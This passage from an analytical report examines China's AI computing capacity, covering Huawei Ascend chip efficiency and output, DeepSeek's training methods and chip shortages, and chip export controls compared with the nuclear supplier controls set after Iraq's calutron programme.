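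Huawei's systems also cost more for the same arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 950DT, the version for training models and generating answers, costs about $20,000 and that Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei is therefore more competitive at generating answers, which often depends on memory bandwidth, than at training.

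Caixin's *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions* (2026) reports that some in the industry doubt that many customers need such large machines. Some experts think that groups of about 64 chips would meet most needs and that reliability matters more than size.

### Energy per operation

A system's energy per operation is its power divided by its speed. For 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's GB200 rack draws roughly 130 kW and has a peak of 180 PFLOPS. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that Huawei's supernode does 2.6 times less arithmetic per watt. This gives:

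- GB200 NVL72: 130 kW / 180 PFLOPS = 0.72 picojoules per operation
- CloudMatrix 384: 0.72 × 2.6 = 1.9 picojoules per operation
- Power of the whole supernode: 1.9 picojoules × 300 PFLOPS = about 560 kW

Older transistors use more energy for each calculation, and the optical links add to the total. Patel and colleagues count 14 optical modules per chip, or about 5,400 in a supernode. Nvidia connects the chips inside its rack with copper, so the signals don't need to be converted to light. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, says one rack contains two miles of copper.

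Nvidia has since widened its lead at low precision. It specifies a peak of 160 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision and 700 EFLOPS at FP8 for a 100 MW Rubin data centre with 40,000 chips, which is 0.63 and 0.14 picojoules per operation. The Ascend 910C has no built-in support for FP8, so a developer who can train at that precision would use about 13 times as much energy per operation on the older Huawei system as on Rubin.

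Huawei says the new optical parts in its 960 supernode save more than 550 kW. Spread over 8 EFLOPS, that is about 0.07 picojoules per operation, or half the total energy a Rubin site uses per operation. The optical links were therefore a large part of the energy penalty, which Huawei can reduce without better lithography.

### Training models on Ascend chips

Running a finished model is easier to divide among weak chips than training one, because separate groups of chips can handle different users' requests. Xu said Huawei's teams worked through early 2025 to help Ascend chips keep up with demand for running DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model. There is less evidence on training, and most of it comes from Huawei.

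In 2025 Huawei reported training two large language models on its Ascend chips. Pangu Ultra has 135 billion parameters and used 8,192 chips. Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters, of which about 39 billion are active for each word, and used about 6,000 chips. Huawei reported 30% utilisation for the larger model and said it performed comparably to DeepSeek-R1. In January 2026 the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator of about 16 billion parameters trained on Ascend servers.

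Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI considers Huawei's programming software, CANN, years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and says Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

CANN may improve as more developers use it and report its faults. According to 黄, Huawei now counts more than 40 models trained on Ascend chips from the start, though their names, sizes and test results are not given. 李 reports that outsiders make up 61% of CANN's developers, outnumbering Huawei's own for the first time.

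The Pangu models are good evidence that Ascend clusters can train very large models, but the failed R2 run suggests that outside developers may find doing so much harder than Huawei does. Both Pangu runs used fewer than 10,000 chips, so they cannot confirm Huawei's figure of 35% utilisation for a cluster of 100,000.

### How many chips China can put in its clusters

Huawei can combine its processors into larger clusters, but however well it connects them, the total computing power available to China cannot exceed that of the chips its factories make and those it can obtain abroad.

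Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. It estimates that Huawei's chips will have the same total speed as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022, and that Nvidia's will match 23 million. Huawei's total would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

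The estimate depends mainly on how much memory Huawei can get. The last column of the table divides the total of 880,000 among the chips, counting each Ascend 950 as about half an H100.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
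| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI assumes CXMT raises its production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of that output, that a smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. The smuggling estimate is much weaker. Epoch AI derives it from unusual rises in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

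Processor dies seem to limit production less than memory does. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s would need 2.14 million good dies of about 400 mm², and a wafer has room for roughly 143. If packaging ruined a fifth of the chips, SMIC would have to process about 3,500 wafers a month at a 45% yield, or 11,500 at 14%. Poor yield could triple the demand on SMIC's scarce immersion machines.

Huawei still gets part of its computing output from foreign dies. Epoch AI expects it to use up its stockpile of TSMC-made dies in 2026. If every 910C made that year contained them, they would account for about 39% of Huawei's computing output. Some 910Cs use dies from SMIC, so the true share is probably lower. Epoch AI says Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through the company Sophgo. If so, Huawei got part of what Fedasiuk and Torres called a pre-sanctions stockpile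 through something closer to smuggling.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80% of China's AI computing power, which implies a Chinese total of roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026. That would be 4.6% of world production if Nvidia were the only other maker, but Google and others also make AI chips in large numbers, so the real share is lower. Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate of 1 to 2% compares China with the whole US-led supply chain, which may explain much of the difference.

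China's share of the computing power already in use is larger, because its companies also own imported Nvidia chips. A survey of large AI clusters in early 2025 found about 15% of their combined speed in China and 75% in the United States. It covered only a fraction of the world's clusters and predates most of the recent construction, so it is a rough guide at best.

The shortage is worst for training, because Epoch AI's estimate includes only 320,000 units of the 950DT. Their combined peak is 320 EFLOPS at FP8, less than half that of the single 100 MW Rubin site in Nvidia's example. China could still give one developer a very powerful machine by putting 100,000 of them in a single cluster, but that would use almost a third of the year's supply.

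Huawei's output should grow, but Epoch AI does not expect it to catch up with Nvidia's. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. An optimistic case for 2030 assumes that 18 times as many wafers go into Chinese HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, up to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

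### Electricity as a substitute for better chips

China generates about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than twice as much as the United States, so it has enough power to run inefficient chips. At about 1.5 kW per chip, as in the CloudMatrix, all 1.5 million Ascends made in 2026 would draw 2.2 GW. Even with 50% more for cooling and other equipment, that is only about 0.3% of China's average power output.

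The cost of electricity is manageable too. A chip that uses 2 kW, including cooling, consumes about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $1,050 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over five years, that adds up to roughly a quarter of the assumed price of a 950DT. Cheap electricity makes an inefficient chip worth running, but the savings are too small to buy many more chips.

Matching the FP8 speed of the 100 MW Rubin site would take 700,000 Ascend 950s, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. If each used as much power as a 910C in a CloudMatrix, they would need about 1 GW, ten times as much as the Rubin site. China could supply that power far more easily than it could spare the chips. Its advantage in electricity would matter more if American companies had plenty of chips but too little power to run them.

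Iraq also counted on idle power plants to run inefficient machines, and its energy penalty was far greater than Huawei's. If Al Tarmiya had drawn only a tenth of its substation's 175 MW all year, it would have used hundreds of times as much electricity as centrifuges doing the same work. But Iraq's ion sources also kept failing, and Huawei is short of memory, problems that spare power cannot solve.

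A country can also spread one training run over several sites if no single site has enough power or space. Ordinary training needs too much communication between sites for this, but with Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In its first tests, with eight groups of chips, the method cut communication by a factor of 500 without making the model worse. Those models were tiny by current standards, and the models tested in 2025 had up to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than Pangu Ultra. For China, the main attraction would be combining chips that different companies and provinces already own.

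## Getting the same AI from less computation

A country that cannot get enough AI chips can try to need fewer of them. Better training methods let a developer reach the same performance with less computation, and researchers have found such methods quickly for more than a decade. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 because it seemed to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. But methods spread more easily than hardware, so American companies, which have far more chips, can adopt them too.

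### How efficiency offsets a shortage of chips

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of AI performance. It multiplies with hardware:

effective computation = operations the chips perform × efficiency of the method

A developer with a tenth of a rival's chips can therefore match the rival's result with a method that is ten times as efficient. If methods improve at a steady rate, a shortage of chips becomes a delay. Suppose the computation needed for a fixed result falls threefold a year. A developer with a tenth of the necessary hardware has to wait until the requirement has fallen tenfold:

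delay = log(10) / log(3) = 2.1 years

A hundredfold shortage would delay the same AI by 4.2 years, only twice as long as a tenfold shortage, because the improvements compound. The delay also depends heavily on the rate of improvement. If the computation required fell by only half each year, a tenfold shortage would cause a delay of 3.3 years.

### How fast training has become more efficient

Researchers usually measure progress by comparing old and new models that perform equally well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted the words in two standard collections of text. It found that the computation needed for a fixed result had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, a tenfold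 shortage of chips could mean a delay of anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. Over the same period, growth in computation improved the models more than better methods did.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They trained small models with and without each improvement and found that most saved less than half the computation. The gains also overlapped, so the newest design measured 7.9 times as efficient as the oldest, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains together.

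The team then repeated the comparison at different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had replaced an older design called the LSTM. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to a typical large training run of 2023, with about 10^22 operations, and estimated these gains since 2012:

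- Replacing LSTMs with transformers: 352 times
- Dividing the computation better between model size and amount of text: 3.7 times
- All the other improvements they counted: 2.6 times

Together these gains made training about 3,360 times as efficient, an average improvement of 2.1 times per year. The first two gains grow with the size of the training run, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of about 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones.

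This is a warning for any country short of chips, but the largest models in the experiments had under 30 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 is a very long extrapolation. Chinese developers also work well above the scale needed to benefit from transformers. DeepSeek's V3 model used about 3 × 10^24 operations, more than 200 times the 2023 reference run. The finding matters more for future methods, some of which may only work well at a scale that Chinese developers cannot reach.

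Other estimates of progress are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines estimates of training computation with scores on a broad set of AI tests. It tracks the least computation any developer had used to reach each score. MIRI is an AI safety organisation in California.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in training computation | Delay from a tenfold shortage |
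|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | Data and model size | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Accuracy at predicting text | 2.1 times | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Accuracy at predicting text | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, median | Score on a broad set of tests | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Score on a broad set of tests | 60 times | 7 months |

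The estimates differ so much partly because they count different things. Test scores also reflect better data and the extra training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can raise scores too. A distilled model looks very efficient if nobody counts the computation that trained the stronger model. Epoch AI, which includes better data in its definition, thinks the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more.

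The high estimates are therefore a better guide to how quickly a follower can use everything others have released to match their earlier results. A country that had to make all its own discoveries would probably progress more slowly.

### The cost of using a model

A developer trains a model once but needs computation for every answer it gives, and a method that reduces the computation for one may increase it for the other. Training a small model on an unusually large amount of text takes more computation at first but reduces the amount needed for every later answer. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, do the reverse. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have, but each answer then took much more computation.

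In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated for Epoch AI that the lowest cost of using AI to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004 a question.

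These figures are prices, so they also reflect cheaper hardware and changing profit margins. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years, or rises 1.4-fold a year. If hardware accounts for 1.4-fold of the 13-fold annual fall in price, about ninefold remains, and a tenfold shortage of chips would delay an equally cheap service by about a year. The delay would be longer if margins also shrank. Roodman and Bye suggest that margins do shrink, because the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

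The rate also varies with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on a harder one.

### What DeepSeek saved with V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways of saving computation and memory, some of which DeepSeek had developed for earlier models:

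- **Mixture of experts.** The model has 671 billion parameters, but it divides most of them into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token, a word or part of a word. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time.
- **Low precision.** DeepSeek did much of the training in FP8, which also takes up less memory than 16-bit numbers.
- **Compressed attention.** For each new token, a language model consults stored notes on the earlier text. DeepSeek compressed these notes, which saves memory when people use the model.
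- **Multi-token prediction.** In training, the model predicts more than one coming token at a time, so it learns more from the same text.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about two months, using 2.79 million chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many, on better chips and performed no better. Llama uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The difference in parameters used per token can explain almost the whole gap in chip-hours.

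This comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency, because Meta had chosen a design that takes a lot of computation to train. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture of experts usually cuts the computation needed by only about half. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3 and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported. V3 was very well engineered, but the computation it took was in line with what researchers already knew about training.

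The widely quoted cost of $5.576 million is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers only the final training of V3, not earlier experiments, salaries, data or the cost of owning the cluster. If each H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million. The $5.576 million figure is reasonable for comparing training runs, but a company starting from nothing could not have built V3 for that amount.

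DeepSeek built R1, released in January 2025, by training V3 to reason, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. Many such methods train a second large model to judge how well the first is doing. DeepSeek's method instead generates several answers to the same question and compares their scores, so it doesn't need a second model. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost much less to train. But the cost of training R1 came on top of the cost of V3, and R1's long chains of reasoning made it expensive to use.

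V3 and R1 are evidence of what skilled engineers can do with a modest number of good foreign chips, but they don't show that China can do without EUV. Both were trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, designed to comply with the first US controls. TSMC made the H800's processor die with EUV machines.

Some of DeepSeek's savings are also harder to obtain on Chinese hardware. Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support FP8, though the newer 950 does. Mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips must hold all the experts even when most are idle. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. HBM is scarce in China, so a method that replaces arithmetic with memory is less helpful there.

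### DeepSeek's shortage of chips in 2026

DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, focuses on the computation and memory needed to handle very long texts. With a million tokens of earlier text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation for each new token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the earlier text.

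A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. This gives:

- V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations
- V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion = 2.5 × 10^24 operations
- V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 operations

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's basic version beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, although V4-Flash took about a quarter less computation to train than V3. But more efficient methods did not lead DeepSeek to settle for fewer chips. It used three times as much computation to train V4-Pro as it had used to train V3.

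DeepSeek's pricing reflected how scarce those chips were. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that V4-Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash, a gap DeepSeek blamed on "constraints in high-end compute capacity". V4-Pro has fewer than four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, so the extra arithmetic explains only part of the difference. DeepSeek expected the price to drop sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes arrived. It warned that it would have trouble serving V4 at full speed until the second half of the year, according to the South China Morning Post.

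Huawei said that part of V4-Flash's training ran on its chips. That is progress, since DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek did not say whether it also used Nvidia chips for V4-Flash. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that Huawei might begin delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 (The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*).

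Liang has said for years that a lack of chips holds DeepSeek back. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him saying in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In July 2026 he said that China trailed the United States in AI by 6 to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). According to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026), he added that DeepSeek had enough computing power only for models of around ten billion parameters. He presumably meant active parameters, since V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion in total.

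A founder speaking to investors has a reason to blame hardware instead of his own team, but larger companies report the same shortage. Tencent invested 166 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Its president still said a lack of computing power would delay its next model, according to Eastmoney's *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive expected the shortage to last another two years. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that new US rules will also limit Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

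### Does efficiency defeat the chokepoint?

After V3, many people concluded that export controls on chips could not work. The argument needs four premises:

1. The computation needed for a given level of AI keeps falling quickly.
2. A country short of chips can learn the better methods or invent its own.
3. Those methods work on the chips it has, in the numbers it has.
4. The level it can then reach is good enough for its purpose.

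There is strong evidence that the computation needed for the same AI performance is falling, though the rate is uncertain, and DeepSeek has shown that Chinese developers can invent efficient methods. It is less clear how well these methods work on Chinese chips, because V3 and R1 ran on Nvidia chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* draws the more modest conclusion from V3 that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop language models from improving. The evidence supports that conclusion, but a country's models can keep improving and still fall further behind.

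Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of every gain in efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach an existing level of performance, because that level now costs less. The performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level with the same budget. A better algorithm therefore helps a latecomer reach last year's level while the leader uses it to go beyond this year's.

The table shows this for two developers, one with ten times as many chips as the other. Methods become three times as efficient each year, and both developers can use them. The figures show effective computation in arbitrary units.

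| Year | Latecomer, constant chips | Leader, constant chips | Leader, three times as many chips each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 300 | 900 |
| 2 | 90 | 900 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 270 | 2,700 | 72,900 |

The latecomer reaches the leader's original level of 100 after 2.1 years. If neither adds chips, it stays 2.1 years behind. If only the leader adds chips, at the rate in the last column, the delay grows by a year every year. This last case is too pessimistic because China's chip production is also growing, but leading American companies are expanding quickly. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

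Latecomers can catch up where better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A leader gains almost nothing from doing it better, while the cost for everyone else keeps falling. Better performance stays useful in direct competition, such as financial trading, where whoever has a small lead can take most of the profit. Whether efficiency is enough therefore depends on whether a country wants a particular capability or wants to match its rivals.

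Chinese developers have kept closer to the leaders than this simple model suggests. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models by about three to six months in reasoning. At a threefold yearly improvement, that lag corresponds to a gap in effective computation of only 1.3 to 1.7 times. Even an 18-month lag, the top of Liang's range, implies a gap of about five times. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

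Several things could explain this. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, and American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. Followers may also improve much faster than threefold a year, as MIRI's estimates suggest, because they know which approaches worked and can learn from stronger models. DeepSeek's figure comes from standard reasoning tests, and the company's own results showed larger gaps in some kinds of knowledge. Pilz and colleagues are probably right that efficiency won't remove a leader's advantage, but the hardware gap is a poor predictor of how many months ahead the leader will be.

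### Secret methods

The model above assumes that everyone can use the same methods, but leading companies have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods spread through leaks, employees who change jobs, or independent discovery by other teams. DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes long technical reports, so its American competitors can adopt its more efficient methods and use them on more chips than DeepSeek has.

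Independent discovery may also require computing power. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate. An invention can look unimpressive in a small test and become valuable only at full scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a hypothetical method that reduces the computation needed twofold at 10^15 operations and a thousandfold at 10^25. A developer with only enough chips for the small test might abandon it. Secrecy therefore makes the chokepoint more effective, because developers who are short of chips must discover efficient methods themselves, and the shortage slows that work.

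### Distillation from stronger models

Distillation helps developers who are behind. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker one to imitate them. This takes less computation than discovering the same skills by trial and error, because a worked answer contains much more information than a mark of right or wrong.

DeepSeek used distillation among its own models to build V4. It first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. A single model then wrote its own answers, and for each token it learned to match the probabilities the specialists would have given. Outsiders usually can't see all of a competing model's token probabilities, but they can still train on its written answers.

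A follower that distils a foreign model benefits from the chips used to train that model. Distillation is therefore closer to copying than to an alternative route, and the owner of the stronger model can try to prevent it by blocking accounts or hiding the model's reasoning. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the gap widens after the crackdown, that would suggest Chinese developers had relied on American models for part of their apparent efficiency, although the new limits on chips could also widen the gap.

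Distillation is also better for catching up than for taking the lead. A model can surpass its teacher with further training, as reasoning models receive, but that training again requires computation.

### Gains that scarcity provokes

Export controls may have encouraged the methods that weaken them. Fortune (2026) makes this argument, noting that Chinese developers had so little processing power that they had to make their models more efficient, and could then cut their prices. V4's memory savings fit the pattern, since memory is especially scarce in China.

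It is hard to tell how much of this progress the controls caused. Companies with plenty of chips also want to cut costs, and the science-test prices that fell more than 700-fold were for OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had begun work on mixture of experts and compressed attention before it trained V3. Even if scarcity made its engineers more inventive, Liang clearly thinks they would achieve more with additional chips.

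### Bomb designs that need less uranium

Nuclear weapons are a partial parallel, since a better design can reduce the uranium a bomb needs. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg of highly enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of about 80%. An implosion bomb needs much less, because a chain reaction is easier to sustain in denser material. Iraq planned an implosion design, and its first 15 kg would have taken about 14 months at Al Tarmiya's intended output, compared with more than four years for the uranium in a Hiroshima-type bomb. The implosion design could therefore have saved Iraq about three years without more separators.

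Like a more efficient algorithm, a bomb design that needs less uranium also helps countries that already have plenty, since they can make several bombs from the amount that one used to require. But the reduction in uranium is much more limited. Physics sets a minimum amount for any practical bomb, while the computation needed to match a 2012 language model has fallen by a factor of thousands and may still be falling. Implosion is also harder to engineer than the Hiroshima design.

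## Whether suppliers can close a route once it is known

In April 1992, nine months after Iraq admitted to its calutrons, the main nuclear suppliers agreed to control equipment for them. Governments have known since 2022 that China can print 7 nm chips without EUV, but they still disagree about how far to restrict the immersion lithography machines it uses.

### How Iraq changed the nuclear control lists

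Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries may sell equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making bomb material only if it comes under international inspection. The treaty did not define such equipment, so in 1974 a committee of suppliers drew up the Trigger List, so named because selling anything on it triggers inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published a slightly longer version in 1978.

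Centrifuge rotors are on the Trigger List because they have hardly any non-nuclear use, while large vacuum pumps are left off because many industries need them. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, much of the secret programme that prompted the new rules consisted of buying such dual-use goods and using them to build Trigger List items.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for more than 13 years after 1977. Strulak, a Polish diplomat, chaired the Warsaw meeting that adopted the group's dual-use rules. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Strulak (1993) blames the gap mainly on commercial interest, because some suppliers did not want stricter conditions on their exports. He does not think the Cold War explains it, since Eastern and Western countries had both tried to revive the group.

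The Gulf War ended the deadlock. In March 1991, 26 countries met in The Hague and decided to draft controls on dual-use goods. Inspectors did not find the calutrons until that summer, so the decision was a response to Iraq's purchasing in general. The members, by then 27, adopted the guidelines and a list of about 65 items in Warsaw on 3 April 1992, and the rules took effect on 1 January 1993.

A supplier should refuse to sell a listed item if the buyer would use it for a nuclear explosive or an uninspected nuclear plant, or if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion. The buyer has to state what the item is for and where it will go. Other sales, such as a pump for a factory, can continue.

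The edition in the IAEA's *Communications of 30 November 1995 Received from Certain Member States* (1996) covers several kinds of equipment useful for EMIS:

| Equipment | Controlled from |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separators | A total ion beam of 50 mA |
| Vacuum pumps | An opening of 38 cm and a speed of 15,000 litres a second |
| High-voltage power supplies | 20,000 volts and 1 ampere, sustained for eight hours |
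| High-current power supplies | 100 volts and 500 amperes, sustained for eight hours and steady to within 0.1% |
| Superconducting magnets | More than 2 tesla, with an inner diameter above 300 mm |

The list defines a separator by what it can do, so it includes machines sold for separating other elements. A machine that can separate neighbouring isotopes of lead can also enrich uranium. Iraq's R120 was designed for 600 mA, 12 times the list's threshold of 50 mA. Even running continuously, a 50 mA machine would collect only about 27 g of uranium-235 a year, so a buyer would need around 500 of them to collect Iraq's first 15 kg in a year. A note in the list gives a much lower output, under 3 g of HEU a year.

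### What the 1992 rules left open

The new list covered large pumps and power supplies, which Iraq had needed to import. But it omitted magnet iron, copper conductor and the graphite for the collectors, although Iraq had imported these too. These materials are so common that licensing every sale would burden many industries for little gain.

Components were another weakness. Under the guidelines, governments were supposed to stop buyers from defeating the controls by importing parts, but in 1996 the members were still looking for "a workable definition" of a component. The controls exempted information in the public domain, including the calutron data that the United States had published in the 1950s. By 1993 a working group had agreed on Trigger List entries for whole electromagnetic plants, but controls on whole plants do not stop a country from building its own.

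It is hard to measure how well the rules worked. Iraq is not a useful test, because it was already under a trade embargo and intrusive inspections when the rules took effect. Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko wrote in *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (2007) that the great majority of countries still relied on foreign suppliers for some critical nuclear items, so refusals to sell could still matter. But they also regard every known case of nuclear proliferation as a failure of export controls. They quote a 2004 warning by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, about a "sophisticated worldwide network" selling systems for making bomb material.

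The dual-use list gave governments grounds to refuse orders they would once have treated as routine. Its effect shrinks as a country learns to make more for itself, as North Korea did with steel and reprocessing chemicals. Even then, the rules can delay the country because domestic production can be slow. Iraq, for example, needed years to produce suitable magnet iron at home.

### The widening of chip controls since 2023

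In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal agreement to restrict lithography sales to China. Japan and the Netherlands introduced licensing rules that year, and the Dutch widened theirs in September 2024. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the slow start gave Chinese firms about two years to stockpile equipment.

In December 2024, the United States restricted software that could reconfigure DUV machines for multipatterning, as well as sales of HBM to China, including memory made in South Korea. Controls on packaging tools are patchier, and are stricter for machines that bond single dies than for those that bond whole wafers.

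The largest remaining gap is in immersion machines. The countrywide ban covers only the most advanced models, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Suppliers may not sell older models to certain named companies, but most Chinese firms can buy them.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would close this gap. It would ban sales of immersion machines to the whole of China and restrict repairs and support for those already there. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that it would also name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law. The sponsors dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching tool from the bill.

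A US bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls on chipmaking tools. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. US rules did not reach the EUV machine that ASML planned to sell in 2018, because too little of it was American. Under the bill, any American technology in a machine would be enough for US rules to apply, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers aim to ban export of DUV chipmaking and etching tools*.

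The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports. The rules at that point were:

| Country | In force | In dispute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Countrywide controls on EUV, the most advanced immersion machines and HBM; company-based controls on older immersion machines | The MATCH Act |
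| Netherlands | No EUV exports to China; licences required for advanced immersion machines | Whether ASML may keep selling older models and servicing machines in China |
| Japan | Licences required for a range of chipmaking equipment | Whether US rules should also bind Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron |

### The case for going further

CNAS argues that the older machines are a greater threat than China's EUV prototype, because they can already produce AI chips in quantity.

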